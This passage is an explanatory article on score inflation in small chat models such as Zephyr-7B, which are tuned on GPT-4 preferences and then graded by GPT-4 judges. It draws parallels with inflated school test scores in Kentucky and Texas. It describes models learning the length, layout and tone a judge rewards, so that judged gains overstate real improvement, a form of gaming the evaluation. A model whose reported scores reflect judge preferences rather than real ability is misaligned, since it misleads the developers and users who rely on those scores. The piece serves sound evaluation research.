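# Score inflation in small chat models graded by AI judges

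## How small chat models are tuned on AI feedback and scored by AI judges

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests rather than only continue the text it receives. Small chat models have roughly one to fifteen billion parameters (adjustable numbers), few enough that a university group or a small company can afford to tune one. Developers used to need many paid people to compare answers and mark the better ones for the model to learn from, and to grade the finished model on open-ended questions that have no answer key. Since 2023, they have often given both jobs to large language models. AI feedback is ratings of answers, or preferences between them, that come from a model instead of people. A judge is a model that scores answers or picks the better of two, and a judged score is the result a judge gives a model on a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts).

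Small chat models often score higher on AI-judged benchmarks after training on AI feedback. Some of the gain may be real, with answers that are more often correct or closer to what the user wanted, and some may come from adapting to the judge. Education researchers use the term score inflation for a rise in scores substantially larger than the improvement people take the scores to measure. How far the term fits small chat models depends on how they are trained and graded.

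Zephyr-7B, which a team at Hugging Face released in October 2023, illustrates those details well. The model is now old, but its developers published the data, the code and a comparison of the separate training steps.

### Zephyr's three training steps

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) set out to turn Mistral 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model without chat training, into an assistant without any human annotation. Everything the small model (the student) learned about answering came from larger models (the teachers). A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 data-centre graphics processors.

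The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the student to reproduce example answers by raising the average log-probability it gives to the example answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The examples came from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues introduced in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) made it by having two copies of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, talk to each other, with one told to act as a human user. For the part of the collection about the world at large, ChatGPT also proposed 30 topics, 30 to 50 subtopics for each, and ten questions on every subtopic, then wrote further questions modelled on those.

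When Tunstall and colleagues trained on the whole collection, the student model capitalised words incorrectly and often said it had no personal experiences, even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation errors, which affected about 5% of the data, removed replies containing that disclaimer, and kept about 200,000 dialogues. This small example shows that a student model readily picks up its teacher's verbal habits along with its abilities.

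For the second step, Tunstall and colleagues took their preference data from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which had gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Each prompt was answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B to GPT-4. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Because GPT-4 was also in the pool, it graded one of its own answers on nearly a quarter of the prompts. Tunstall and colleagues averaged the scores, took the answer with the highest mean as "chosen", and picked the "rejected" answer at random from the other three.

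The third step was preference tuning, which makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Zephyr's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023) designed for human preferences. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability.

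Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate $r$ and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model under that arrangement has a known form: it gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward and got

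$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that difference. What remains is a loss that one can minimise directly, without a reward network or reinforcement learning:

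$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(x,y_w)-g(x,y_l)\big]\Big),\qquad g(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all such triples, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ their number, so the loss is an average over them.
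- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the student as it stood after SFT.
- $\beta$ is the strength of the pull back towards the reference model. Zephyr's developers set it to 0.1.

The log-ratio $g$ measures how much more likely the student is to give an answer than it was after SFT. At the start, the student and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as $g$ for the chosen answer rises relative to $g$ for the rejected one. Each update gives the most weight to pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

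With $\beta=0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ reaches 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the chosen answer, when the two log-ratios differ by 10. Answers in UltraFeedback average about 300 tokens (word pieces), so across two answers of that length, shifting each token's probability by less than 2% is enough to produce this difference. Slight habits of phrasing that recur throughout an answer can therefore move the loss. The loss contains no information about why GPT-4 scored one answer above another, so DPO pushes the student towards whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which may include accuracy, length or neater layout.

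### How three benchmarks turn answers into a score

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel post about Hawaii and must then rewrite it with every sentence beginning with the letter A. GPT-4 grades the answer to each turn from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the mean of the 160 grades. (The Zephyr paper speaks of 160 questions, which are these 80 with their two turns.)

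AlpacaEval works by comparison. The model answers 805 single-turn prompts, and the judge sees each answer next to the answer of a fixed baseline model, in random order. The score is the win rate,

$$\text{winrate}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m,z_b,x)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the prompts, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the model and the baseline to prompt $x$, and $f$ is the judge's preference for the model's answer, from 0 to 1. A model that plays against itself gets 50%. In the version that Zephyr's developers used, GPT-4 was the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the baseline. AlpacaEval 2.0 has GPT-4 Turbo in both roles. The level of a win rate depends heavily on these choices: AlpacaEval's first leaderboard has GPT-4 at 95.3%, while Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, list it at 23.6% under the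 second version. They also introduced the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which came after Zephyr. Its prompts were selected from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the benchmark uses two prompts from each of 250 highly rated topic clusters, 500 in all. The judge compares the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry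 fit, the same statistical model that underlies DPO, converts the verdicts into a win rate.

The judge's instructions for Arena-Hard, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) reprints, tell it to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with that answer, and then consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. This is a reasonable way to catch errors, but it also makes the judge's own answer part of the standard they are judged against.

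| Benchmark | Prompts | Default judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | GPT-4 | none (grades from 1 to 10) |
| AlpacaEval, first version | 805 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) |

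Small-model developers were still reporting these benchmarks in 2026, often with newer judges. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of 3-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, gives scores on Arena Hard and WildBench, which use AI judges, and on MATH, which has an answer key. Its 14-billion-parameter model leads Qwen3 14B by 55.1 to 42.7 on Arena Hard and by 90.4 to 87.0 on MATH. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025) kept AlpacaEval 2 but replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 as judge, for reliability and to cut the cost by about 90%. They call the benchmark a trade-off but kept it because very few other evaluations reliably test chat ability. Research on preference tuning still uses the older set, as in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1 and MT-Bench. Researchers also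 use judges with public weights, which no company can alter or withdraw. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) runs Arena-Hard with DeepSeek-V3 and with models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-4-31B grade eight small open models on all three benchmarks. Under that judge, Olmo-3-7B scored 51% on Arena-Hard v0.1 and 13% on v2.0, which has different prompts and baselines.

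The original case for the benchmarks has also weakened. Their developers justified them by how closely their rankings matched those from human votes in Chatbot Arena. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found lower correlations than the developers had reported at release, with one of the largest drops for AlpacaEval.

### What Zephyr scored

Zephyr-7B's headline result was a score of 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama-2-Chat-70B, a model ten times its size that Meta had tuned on a large body of human feedback. On AlpacaEval, the larger model stayed slightly ahead, with 92.66% to Zephyr's 90.60% and standard errors of about one point. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 7.94 and 8.99 on MT-Bench, and Tunstall and colleagues noted that Zephyr was much weaker than such models in maths and coding.

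They also trained versions with some steps left out or changed, to see what each step contributed. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (win %) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, one epoch | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT only, one epoch | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT, then DPO for one epoch | 7.00 | 86.07 |
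| Released model: SFT, then DPO for three epochs | 7.34 | 90.60 |

One epoch of DPO did not produce the large increase on both benchmarks that Tunstall and colleagues describe for the full recipe. It raised MT-Bench from 6.64 to 7.00, but AlpacaEval only from 85.65 to 86.07, a gain of about a third of the standard error on either figure. Most of the AlpacaEval gain came with the second and third epochs. By then the student was ranking its training pairs almost perfectly, a sign of overfitting. The developers saw this, found that it did not hurt the judged scores, and chose three epochs because MT-Bench was highest there.

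The third row of the table may be the most informative. The student's scores fell when it only imitated the answers that GPT-4 had ranked first, but rose when DPO trained it on those answers together with lower-ranked ones. This may mean that GPT-4's rankings in UltraFeedback were more useful than the answers themselves, many of which came from middling models. The comparison does not prove this, because the training method changed along with the data.

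Zephyr compared less well with Llama-2-Chat-70B on tests with answer keys. The larger model led on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects (69.83 to 61.44), on ARC, which asks science questions (67.32 to 62.03), and on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation (87.33 to 84.52). Zephyr led only on TruthfulQA, which checks for common misconceptions (57.44 to 44.92). That comparison is suspect because Cui and colleagues had included all of TruthfulQA's questions among the UltraFeedback prompts. These scores don't contradict the MT-Bench result, since a model can know less and still converse better, and knowledge depends a good deal on size. But a reader who saw only the MT-Bench score would think too highly of the small model.

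### GPT-4 as teacher and judge

GPT-4 scored the answers used to build Zephyr's preference pairs. DPO then made Zephyr more likely to give the kind of answer that GPT-4 scores highly, and GPT-4 also graded the trained model on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench score alone therefore cannot show whether Zephyr learned to reason better or learned only the tone and layout that GPT-4 rates highly, since either could raise it.

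Before Zephyr, Ding and colleagues had already used ChatGPT to grade a model trained on ChatGPT's dialogues. GPT-4 had written most of the test questions. The model scored 9.02 out of 10, just ahead of the best rival at 8.96.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench answers matched those of human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. If GPT-4 stands in for people that well, it is reasonable to train models on its preferences as a cheap substitute for human ones. But the agreement was measured on six models from early 2023. The three open ones were a base model and two that had learned by imitating example answers, and none had been preference-tuned on GPT-4's own ratings. Dubois and colleagues note, in discussing answer length, that a feature can predict human preferences well at first and stop doing so once developers optimise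 against the metric. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 would agree with people about a model like Zephyr, which was tuned on GPT-4's ratings.

Tunstall and colleagues name the use of GPT-4 as evaluator as the main limitation of their study, since it is known to favour models distilled from it and wordy answers that may be wrong. AlpacaEval's leaderboard carries a similar caution about models fine-tuned on the judge's outputs, and its documentation advises against using the benchmark to decide whether to release a model. The Zephyr paper has no comparison of the model before and after DPO except on judged benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues conclude from tests with answer keys that DPO improves academic performance, but they compare Zephyr there with other developers' models, most of them built on different base models. They give no MMLU score for their own model after SFT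 and before DPO.

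## What score inflation means and how to measure it

Any test of a broad ability covers only a small sample of it. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, a guide to educational testing for general readers, imagines an employer who wants interns with large vocabularies. The employer tests applicants on 40 words that some will know and others won't, and uses the scores to estimate how large their vocabularies are. This works unless someone teaches the applicants those 40 words just before the test. Their scores then rise, and the employer can no longer tell who has the larger vocabulary, even though there is nothing wrong with the words or the test.

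In testing, a domain is the whole body of knowledge and skill that a test samples. Koretz defines score inflation as a rise in scores without a matching rise in proficiency in the domain. A gain shows greater proficiency only if it generalises, so that the same test-takers would also do better on other questions from the domain. Koretz therefore treats validity as a property of the conclusions drawn from a test, not of the test itself. A high MT-Bench score is good evidence that GPT-4 rates a model's answers to those 80 questions highly, but much weaker evidence that the model is a better assistant.

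Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models, for instance in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), two tests of the same ability should agree to some extent, and more closely than either agrees with tests of something else. For example, scores on MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of maths problems, should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If they do, one test can serve as a check on the other. For this check, Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, ask what people would have concluded from a lower-stakes test of the same domain. An audit test is a lower-stakes test of this kind that nobody trained for or selected on.

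Agreement between two tests does not rule out inflation. In Kentucky, the correlation between the state's high-stakes test and an audit test held steady while the state scores became severely inflated (Koretz, 2015, *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*). Correlation depends on how test-takers rank, and their ranking does not change if every score rises by the same amount. The title of *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes a similar pattern for leaked test questions. Developers of AI-judged benchmarks point out that their rankings match human votes, which supports the rankings but does not show whether a given model's gain is real.

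### Random error, constant bias and leaked questions

A score can mislead without being inflated. Suppose a judge grades a model before and after training, and write the two scores as $s_0$ and $s_1$. Each is the sum of the real quality of the answers $q$, the judge's bias towards them $b$, and random error $\varepsilon$. The gain is then

$$s_1-s_0=(q_1-q_0)+(b_1-b_0)+(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0).$$

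If the employer swaps "feckless" for the equally difficult "parsimonious", some applicants gain a point and others lose one, but the average stays the same. These changes are random error. Random error is as likely to make a single gain look too small as too large, and a longer test reduces it.

A judge that overrates a model's answers by the same amount before and after training gets the level wrong but the gain right, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high still shows correctly how much weight someone has lost. The measured gain is inflated when training changes the answers in a way that the bias rewards. If a judge favours long answers and tuning makes the answers longer, $b_1$ is larger than $b_0$, and the difference is added to the measured gain. Evidence that a judge is biased is therefore not enough to show inflation. For example, GPT-4 may have favoured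 Zephyr for its resemblance to OpenAI's models, but Zephyr had already learned from ChatGPT's dialogues before DPO. Any of that bias already present before DPO would cancel out of the gain from DPO, though it would still distort the comparison with Llama-2-Chat-70B.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which questions from a benchmark turn up in the training data. As *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) explains, a better score may then reflect either better ability or memory of the questions. *C²LEVA* (2024) distinguishes developers who train on test data deliberately, which is cheating, from those who do it by accident. Fresh questions solve the problem in both cases, but they do not help against a model that has learned what a judge likes, because the model can use that knowledge on prompts it has never seen.

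Some researchers define contamination more broadly. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) counts a model as contaminated if it trained on data from the same distribution as the test, even if it never saw the test items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) includes any information that points towards the correct answer. Under such definitions, much ordinary tuning would count as contamination. It seems more useful to keep the word for leaked test items and to describe other cases by what the training changed.

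The causes of score inflation are also disputed in education. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, named after the 1980s discovery that every American state was reporting above-average scores, blames lax security and cheating. It calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and objects that an early experiment named neither the district nor the tests. The objection is fair, but an audit test can reveal a gap whatever caused it. The cause does affect the remedy, because new prompts are enough to fix a leak, but a model that has adapted to its judge needs a different judge or none at all.

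### Kinds of test preparation

The usual classification of test preparation goes back to *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001), and Koretz and Hamilton developed it further in 2006. Supporters of high-stakes testing hope that schools will teach more, teach better and work harder, all of which should produce real learning. Cheating produces no learning, while reallocation and coaching can produce real gains, inflation or both. Koretz also lists "alignment", meaning a closer match between teaching and the official standards, but calls it reallocation by another name. The table replaces alignment with changing who takes the test, a tactic described in Brookings' *The costs of misusing test based accountability in schools*.

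| Kind | In a school | In preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| More teaching | Longer lessons | More preference pairs on more subjects |
| Better teaching | A better curriculum or method | More accurate preferences, or a better training method |
| Harder work | Pupils and teachers make more effort | None |
| Reallocation | Teachers move time to topics on the test | Developers move training towards the kinds of prompt on the benchmark |
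| Coaching | Pupils learn tricks that suit the test's format | The model picks up the length, layout and tone that the judge rewards |
| Cheating | Teachers give out the answers | Developers deliberately train on the benchmark's own prompts |
| Changing who is tested | Schools exempt weak pupils | None |

Harder work has no counterpart in models because a model has no spare effort to apply. Developers can let it write out more reasoning before it answers, but that is a setting they can keep the same for every test. Changing who is tested has no counterpart either, because a benchmark gives all its prompts to one model and the developer cannot leave out the hard ones. Developers can, however, train several versions and publish the best, as Zephyr's developers did when they chose three epochs by MT-Bench score. Selecting among finished models in this way can raise a score without changing how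 any of them learns.

To separate reallocation from coaching, Koretz treats a test as a bundle of performance elements, meaning everything that affects the score, from knowledge of a topic to familiarity with a question format. An element's test weight $w_i$ is how strongly the score responds to it. Its inference weight $v_i$ is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. If training changes performance on element $i$ by $\Delta p_i$, the score rises by $\sum_i w_i\,\Delta p_i$ and the real improvement is $\sum_i v_i\,\Delta p_i$, which leaves

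$$\text{inflation}=\sum_i (w_i-v_i)\,\Delta p_i .$$

Reallocation shifts effort from elements that matter but carry little weight on the test to elements that carry a lot. Over four years, New York's eighth-grade maths test covered the angles around parallel lines six times. It never covered another algebra standard, understanding that numerical information can take arithmetic, algebraic or graphical form. A teacher who dropped that standard to spend more time on angles would have raised scores. The pupils would have known more about angles, so the higher scores would have been misleading only as a measure of algebra as a whole.

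Coaching works on elements with an inference weight of zero or close to it, and it can exaggerate mastery even of the tested topic. Koretz's example is Pythagoras' theorem, which gives the third side of a right-angled triangle from the other two. Test writers like whole numbers, so many questions use triangles with sides in the ratio 3:4:5. A preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorise the common ratios. A pupil who relies on these ratios can answer 10 when the short sides are 6 and 8, but can't solve a triangle with short sides of 4 and 5, because its third side is the square root of 41 and fits none of the memorised ratios.

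The same distinction applies to small chat models. Reallocation occurs if developers tune a model only on single questions in English and it gets better at those but worse at long conversations. AlpacaEval would register only the improvement, because all its prompts are single-turn. Coaching occurs if the model learns to put numbered steps under bold headings because GPT-4 ranks such answers higher. A wrong proof in that layout may then outscore an equally wrong one in plain text. To tell the two apart, one can change the prompts and keep the same judge, which should shrink a gain from reallocation, or have a judge with different scoring preferences grade the same answers, which should shrink a gain from coaching.

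Neither kind is always harmful. Koretz thinks it sensible to show young children how to fill in a machine-readable answer sheet, since a child who can't do it will score too low. The same is largely true of a base model that keeps writing after it has answered, and a little training on format makes its score more accurate.

*Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that the common proposal of matching a test closely to the curriculum isn't enough to make teaching to the test harmless, because even a well-matched test is still a sample. The sample can be exploited because it is predictable. Arena-Hard draws its prompts from real users, which makes them more relevant, but any model can still adapt to a judge that applies the same instructions every time.

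### The retained share

An audit test turns the idea of inflation into a number. Let $J$ be the gain on the judged benchmark and $A$ the gain of the same model on the audit test, each in standard deviations. Then

$$J=R+I,\qquad A=cR+e,$$

- $R$ is the real gain on the target, meaning the whole domain that the scores are supposed to reflect.
- $I$ is inflation.
- $c$ is the fraction of the real gain that shows up on the audit test.
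- $e$ is random error in the audit gain. (The judged gain has error too, left out here for simplicity.)

The retained share is the audit gain divided by the judged gain:

$$S=\frac{A}{J}=\frac{cR+e}{R+I}.$$

If the audit reflects the real gain in full ($c=1$) and the error is negligible, $S$ is the fraction of the judged gain that is real, and $1-S$ is the fraction that is inflated. $S$ becomes unstable when the judged gain is small compared with its error.

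Standard deviations put the two gains on a common scale, since a point of win rate and a point on a maths test are different units. In schools, the standard deviation describes the spread of pupils' scores. For models, it can describe the spread across a fixed group of comparison models that take both tests. Suppose preference tuning raises a model's win rate by 8 points and its audit score by 1 point, and the comparison models have standard deviations of 20 points on win rate and 10 on the audit. The judged gain is 0.40 standard deviations and the audit gain is 0.10, so the retained share is 25%. The result depends on the choice of comparison models. If many of them have adapted to the judge to different degrees, their judged scores will be more spread out, and the same 8 points will amount to fewer standard deviations.

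If the audit were perfect, the real gain in the example would be 0.10 and the inflation 0.30. But suppose the audit covers only half of the target, such as maths and factual questions, and leaves out following instructions and explaining clearly. The real gain and the inflation then also depend on what happened in the half it leaves out. In every row below, the judged gain is 0.40 and the audit gain is 0.10. The real gain is the average of the gains in the two halves, measured on a common scale.

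| Gain in the half the audit covers | Gain in the other half | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Reading the retained share as the real fraction gives an inflation estimate of 0.30 in all four cases. This is right in the first row, where both halves improved equally. It is too high in the second row, where $c$ is 0.5, and in the third, where there is no inflation. It is too low in the last row, where the model got worse at what the audit leaves out. Preference tuning probably improves the manner of an answer more than the knowledge in it, so an audit of only questions with answer keys will tend to overstate inflation. One can add a second audit for the missing half, or draw a narrower conclusion, such as that little of the judged gain reflects better maths.

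An audit can also fail because its own scores are inflated. If a quarter of the inflation carries over to the audit, a model with no real gain and 0.40 of inflation will show an audit gain of 0.10. Koretz describes how this happens in schools. Many testing programmes put two years' results on the same scale by repeating a few secret questions. Those questions resemble the published ones, so pupils who have practised on old tests do better on them too, and the standard statistical checks miss this. Keeping the questions secret therefore doesn't make the test independent, and a new set of prompts graded by the same judge is a poor audit for the same reason.

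### How far the school comparison holds

Inflation is only one possible reason for a gap between scores on two tests. Ho and Polikoff point out that weaker pupils may start to opt out of one test, or that pupils may try harder on the one that counts. Neither applies to a small chat model, which takes every test it is given and does not get bored or anxious. For models, "low stakes" must therefore mean low selection pressure rather than low effort. A test is low-stakes if nobody trained the model for it or used it to choose between versions, even if the test is famous.

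Experiments are also easier with models than in schools. School studies often compare one year's pupils with the next year's, because nobody can send the same children through school again under a different policy. Developers can test the same model before and after tuning, then go back to the earlier version and tune it on preferences from another source. But a tuning experiment often has only one trained model for each method, while a school study may average over thousands of pupils.

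Incentives affect a model's developers rather than the model itself. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Economists describe a principal, such as the owner of a firm, who can measure only part of what an agent does and so gets more of that part. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies this approach to combining a benchmark's items into one score. Here the developer is the agent, and the principal is whoever relies on the score.

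But a model can adapt to a judge even if nobody has an incentive to make it do so. Koretz observes that teachers have to notice that a test is predictable and find a way to use this. Preference tuning automatically shifts a model toward the kinds of answers the judge prefers, so a developer who has never looked at a leaderboard can end up with a coached model.

An AI judge is also more like the grader of a written exam than a multiple-choice answer key, because its grades depend partly on style. Human grading does not prevent score inflation, since most of Kentucky's inflated state test consisted of written answers and practical tasks. Studies have also found that teachers adapted their lessons to the scoring rules, but those teachers had to work out what graders wanted from published rules and old papers. Zephyr was trained on GPT-4's own verdicts, as if a pupil had practised on tens of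 thousands of essays marked by the future examiner. A judge's preference for a certain layout can also affect the grade on any subject, whereas the 3:4:5 trick works only on triangles.

The comparison with school testing is weakest on the target, meaning what the score is supposed to measure. Schools have published standards, but even these don't fully define the target. Koretz notes that an employer near Washington who hires from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia expects the same maths from everyone, whatever the local standards. Chat models have no agreed curriculum. A gain from neater layout is inflation if the target is correct reasoning, but partly real if the target is how useful people find the answers, because readers find a well-organised answer easier to use. Researchers therefore need to state the target before they choose an audit.

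## What schools found when high-stakes scores were checked against other tests

In 1987, a large American city school district replaced its standardised test with a newer one, and its published scores fell. By 1990, the maths scores had recovered. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. Teachers no longer had a reason to prepare pupils for it, so its results could be used to check the recovery.

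### The first audit

The district took part on condition of anonymity, so Koretz and colleagues called the old test C and the new one B. Both were commercial multiple-choice tests. The district published each school's median score as a grade equivalent, the grade and month in which a typical pupil nationally would get that score. Third-graders took the test in spring, when the national median was 3.7, meaning the seventh month of third grade.

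| Year | Test | Role of the test | Median maths grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Official test, last year | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | Official test, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | Official test, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | Audit | 3.83 |

In the published results, maths scores fell by about half a school year and then recovered completely. On the old test, however, pupils in 1990 scored about four months below those in 1986. Even this comparison makes the district look better than it should, because the norms for Test C (the national results used to calculate its grade equivalents) were seven years older than those for Test B, and easier. On newer norms, the 1990 median on Test C was 3.7, about six months below the median on Test B. The median on Test B had also been 3.7 in its first year, when teachers barely knew the test, which suggests that little of its later rise came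 from better maths.

Test C was the official test in 1986, so its scores that year were probably inflated too. The fall on Test C therefore does not mean that third-graders knew less maths in 1990 than in 1986.

Some schools had gaps far larger than the median. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. Only five did better on Test C, by about three months at most. One school's third-graders had a median of 8.4 on Test B, an eighth-grade level, while the best school on Test C reached 5.1. Test B's scale stretches out high scores, which accounts for some of that difference.

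About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so Koretz and colleagues could also compare each pupil's two scores. In maths, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C. In reading, the percentiles were 42 and 38, and the grade equivalents were the same. The small difference in reading fits the history of those scores, which fell by eight months when Test B was introduced and had regained only one month by 1990, leaving hardly any gain that could have been inflated.

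To check whether children had made less effort on a test that didn't count, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the official test. This form had different questions written to the same plan and no stakes, so low effort should have lowered its scores too. The median grade equivalents were 4.9 on the official form and 4.8 on the parallel form in maths, 4.2 and 4.1 in reading, and 4.7 and 4.8 in vocabulary. Practice on the official test may have raised scores on the parallel form and hidden some loss of effort, and Koretz and colleagues could not separate the two effects. But for low effort to explain the whole gap in maths, practice from a single sitting would have had to raise scores by about seven months to offset an equally large drop from low effort.

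Results on the parallel form also suggest that pupils had learned things that worked on any test built to the same plan as Test B, rather than just memorising its questions. A fresh version of Test B would therefore have made the inflated scores look sound.

Koretz and colleagues also wrote an alternate test that matched Test B and the local curriculum in content but not in format, with open-ended questions and questions with several correct answers. Because such questions are harder, they first matched scores on the two tests by giving both in two other districts, one with low stakes and one whose high-stakes test was not Test B. After this adjustment, pupils in the audited district still scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading on the alternate test than on Test B. This is the most convincing comparison in the study, because differences in content and difficulty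 can explain little of the gap.

### State tests against the national test

Later researchers mostly checked high-stakes scores against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes in each participating state. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, trained administrators give the test instead of the class teacher, and no school receives a score. Teachers therefore have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

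In the 1990s, pupils in Texas had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school. The scores also affected how the state judged teachers and principals, and sometimes their pay. TAAS scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared the gains with those on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about the same as in the country as a whole. Across the subjects and groups, TAAS gains were two to six times as large as NAEP gains.

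Texas's fourth-grade maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than the national average. But the TAAS gains were larger still, which shows that reported gains can be inflated even when a state has made real progress.

Haney's *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* also reports that older pupils' results on two sets of tests moved in opposite directions. Between 1994 and 1997, the proportion who passed all three TAAS graduation tests rose by 20%, while the pass rate on a separate college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. This is weaker evidence than the NAEP comparison because pass rates depend on each test's pass mark, and the pupils who take a college-readiness test are not representative of their year.

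Kentucky promised teachers money if their pupils did better on its state test (Education Week, 1998). In a 1998 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the state's gains on that test with its gains on NAEP. The maths gains were about four times as large on the state test. Fourth-grade reading rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. Small classes in Tennessee, whose effect Klein and colleagues use as a yardstick, raised third-grade reading by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so Kentucky's reading gain, if real, would have been three times as large.

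The pattern extended beyond two states. The economist Brian Jacob compared several states' tests with NAEP and found that gains on the state tests were about double those on NAEP. In New York, maths gains on the state test were about seven times the NAEP gains in grade 8 and three times in grade 4. The table shows these ratios as retained shares.

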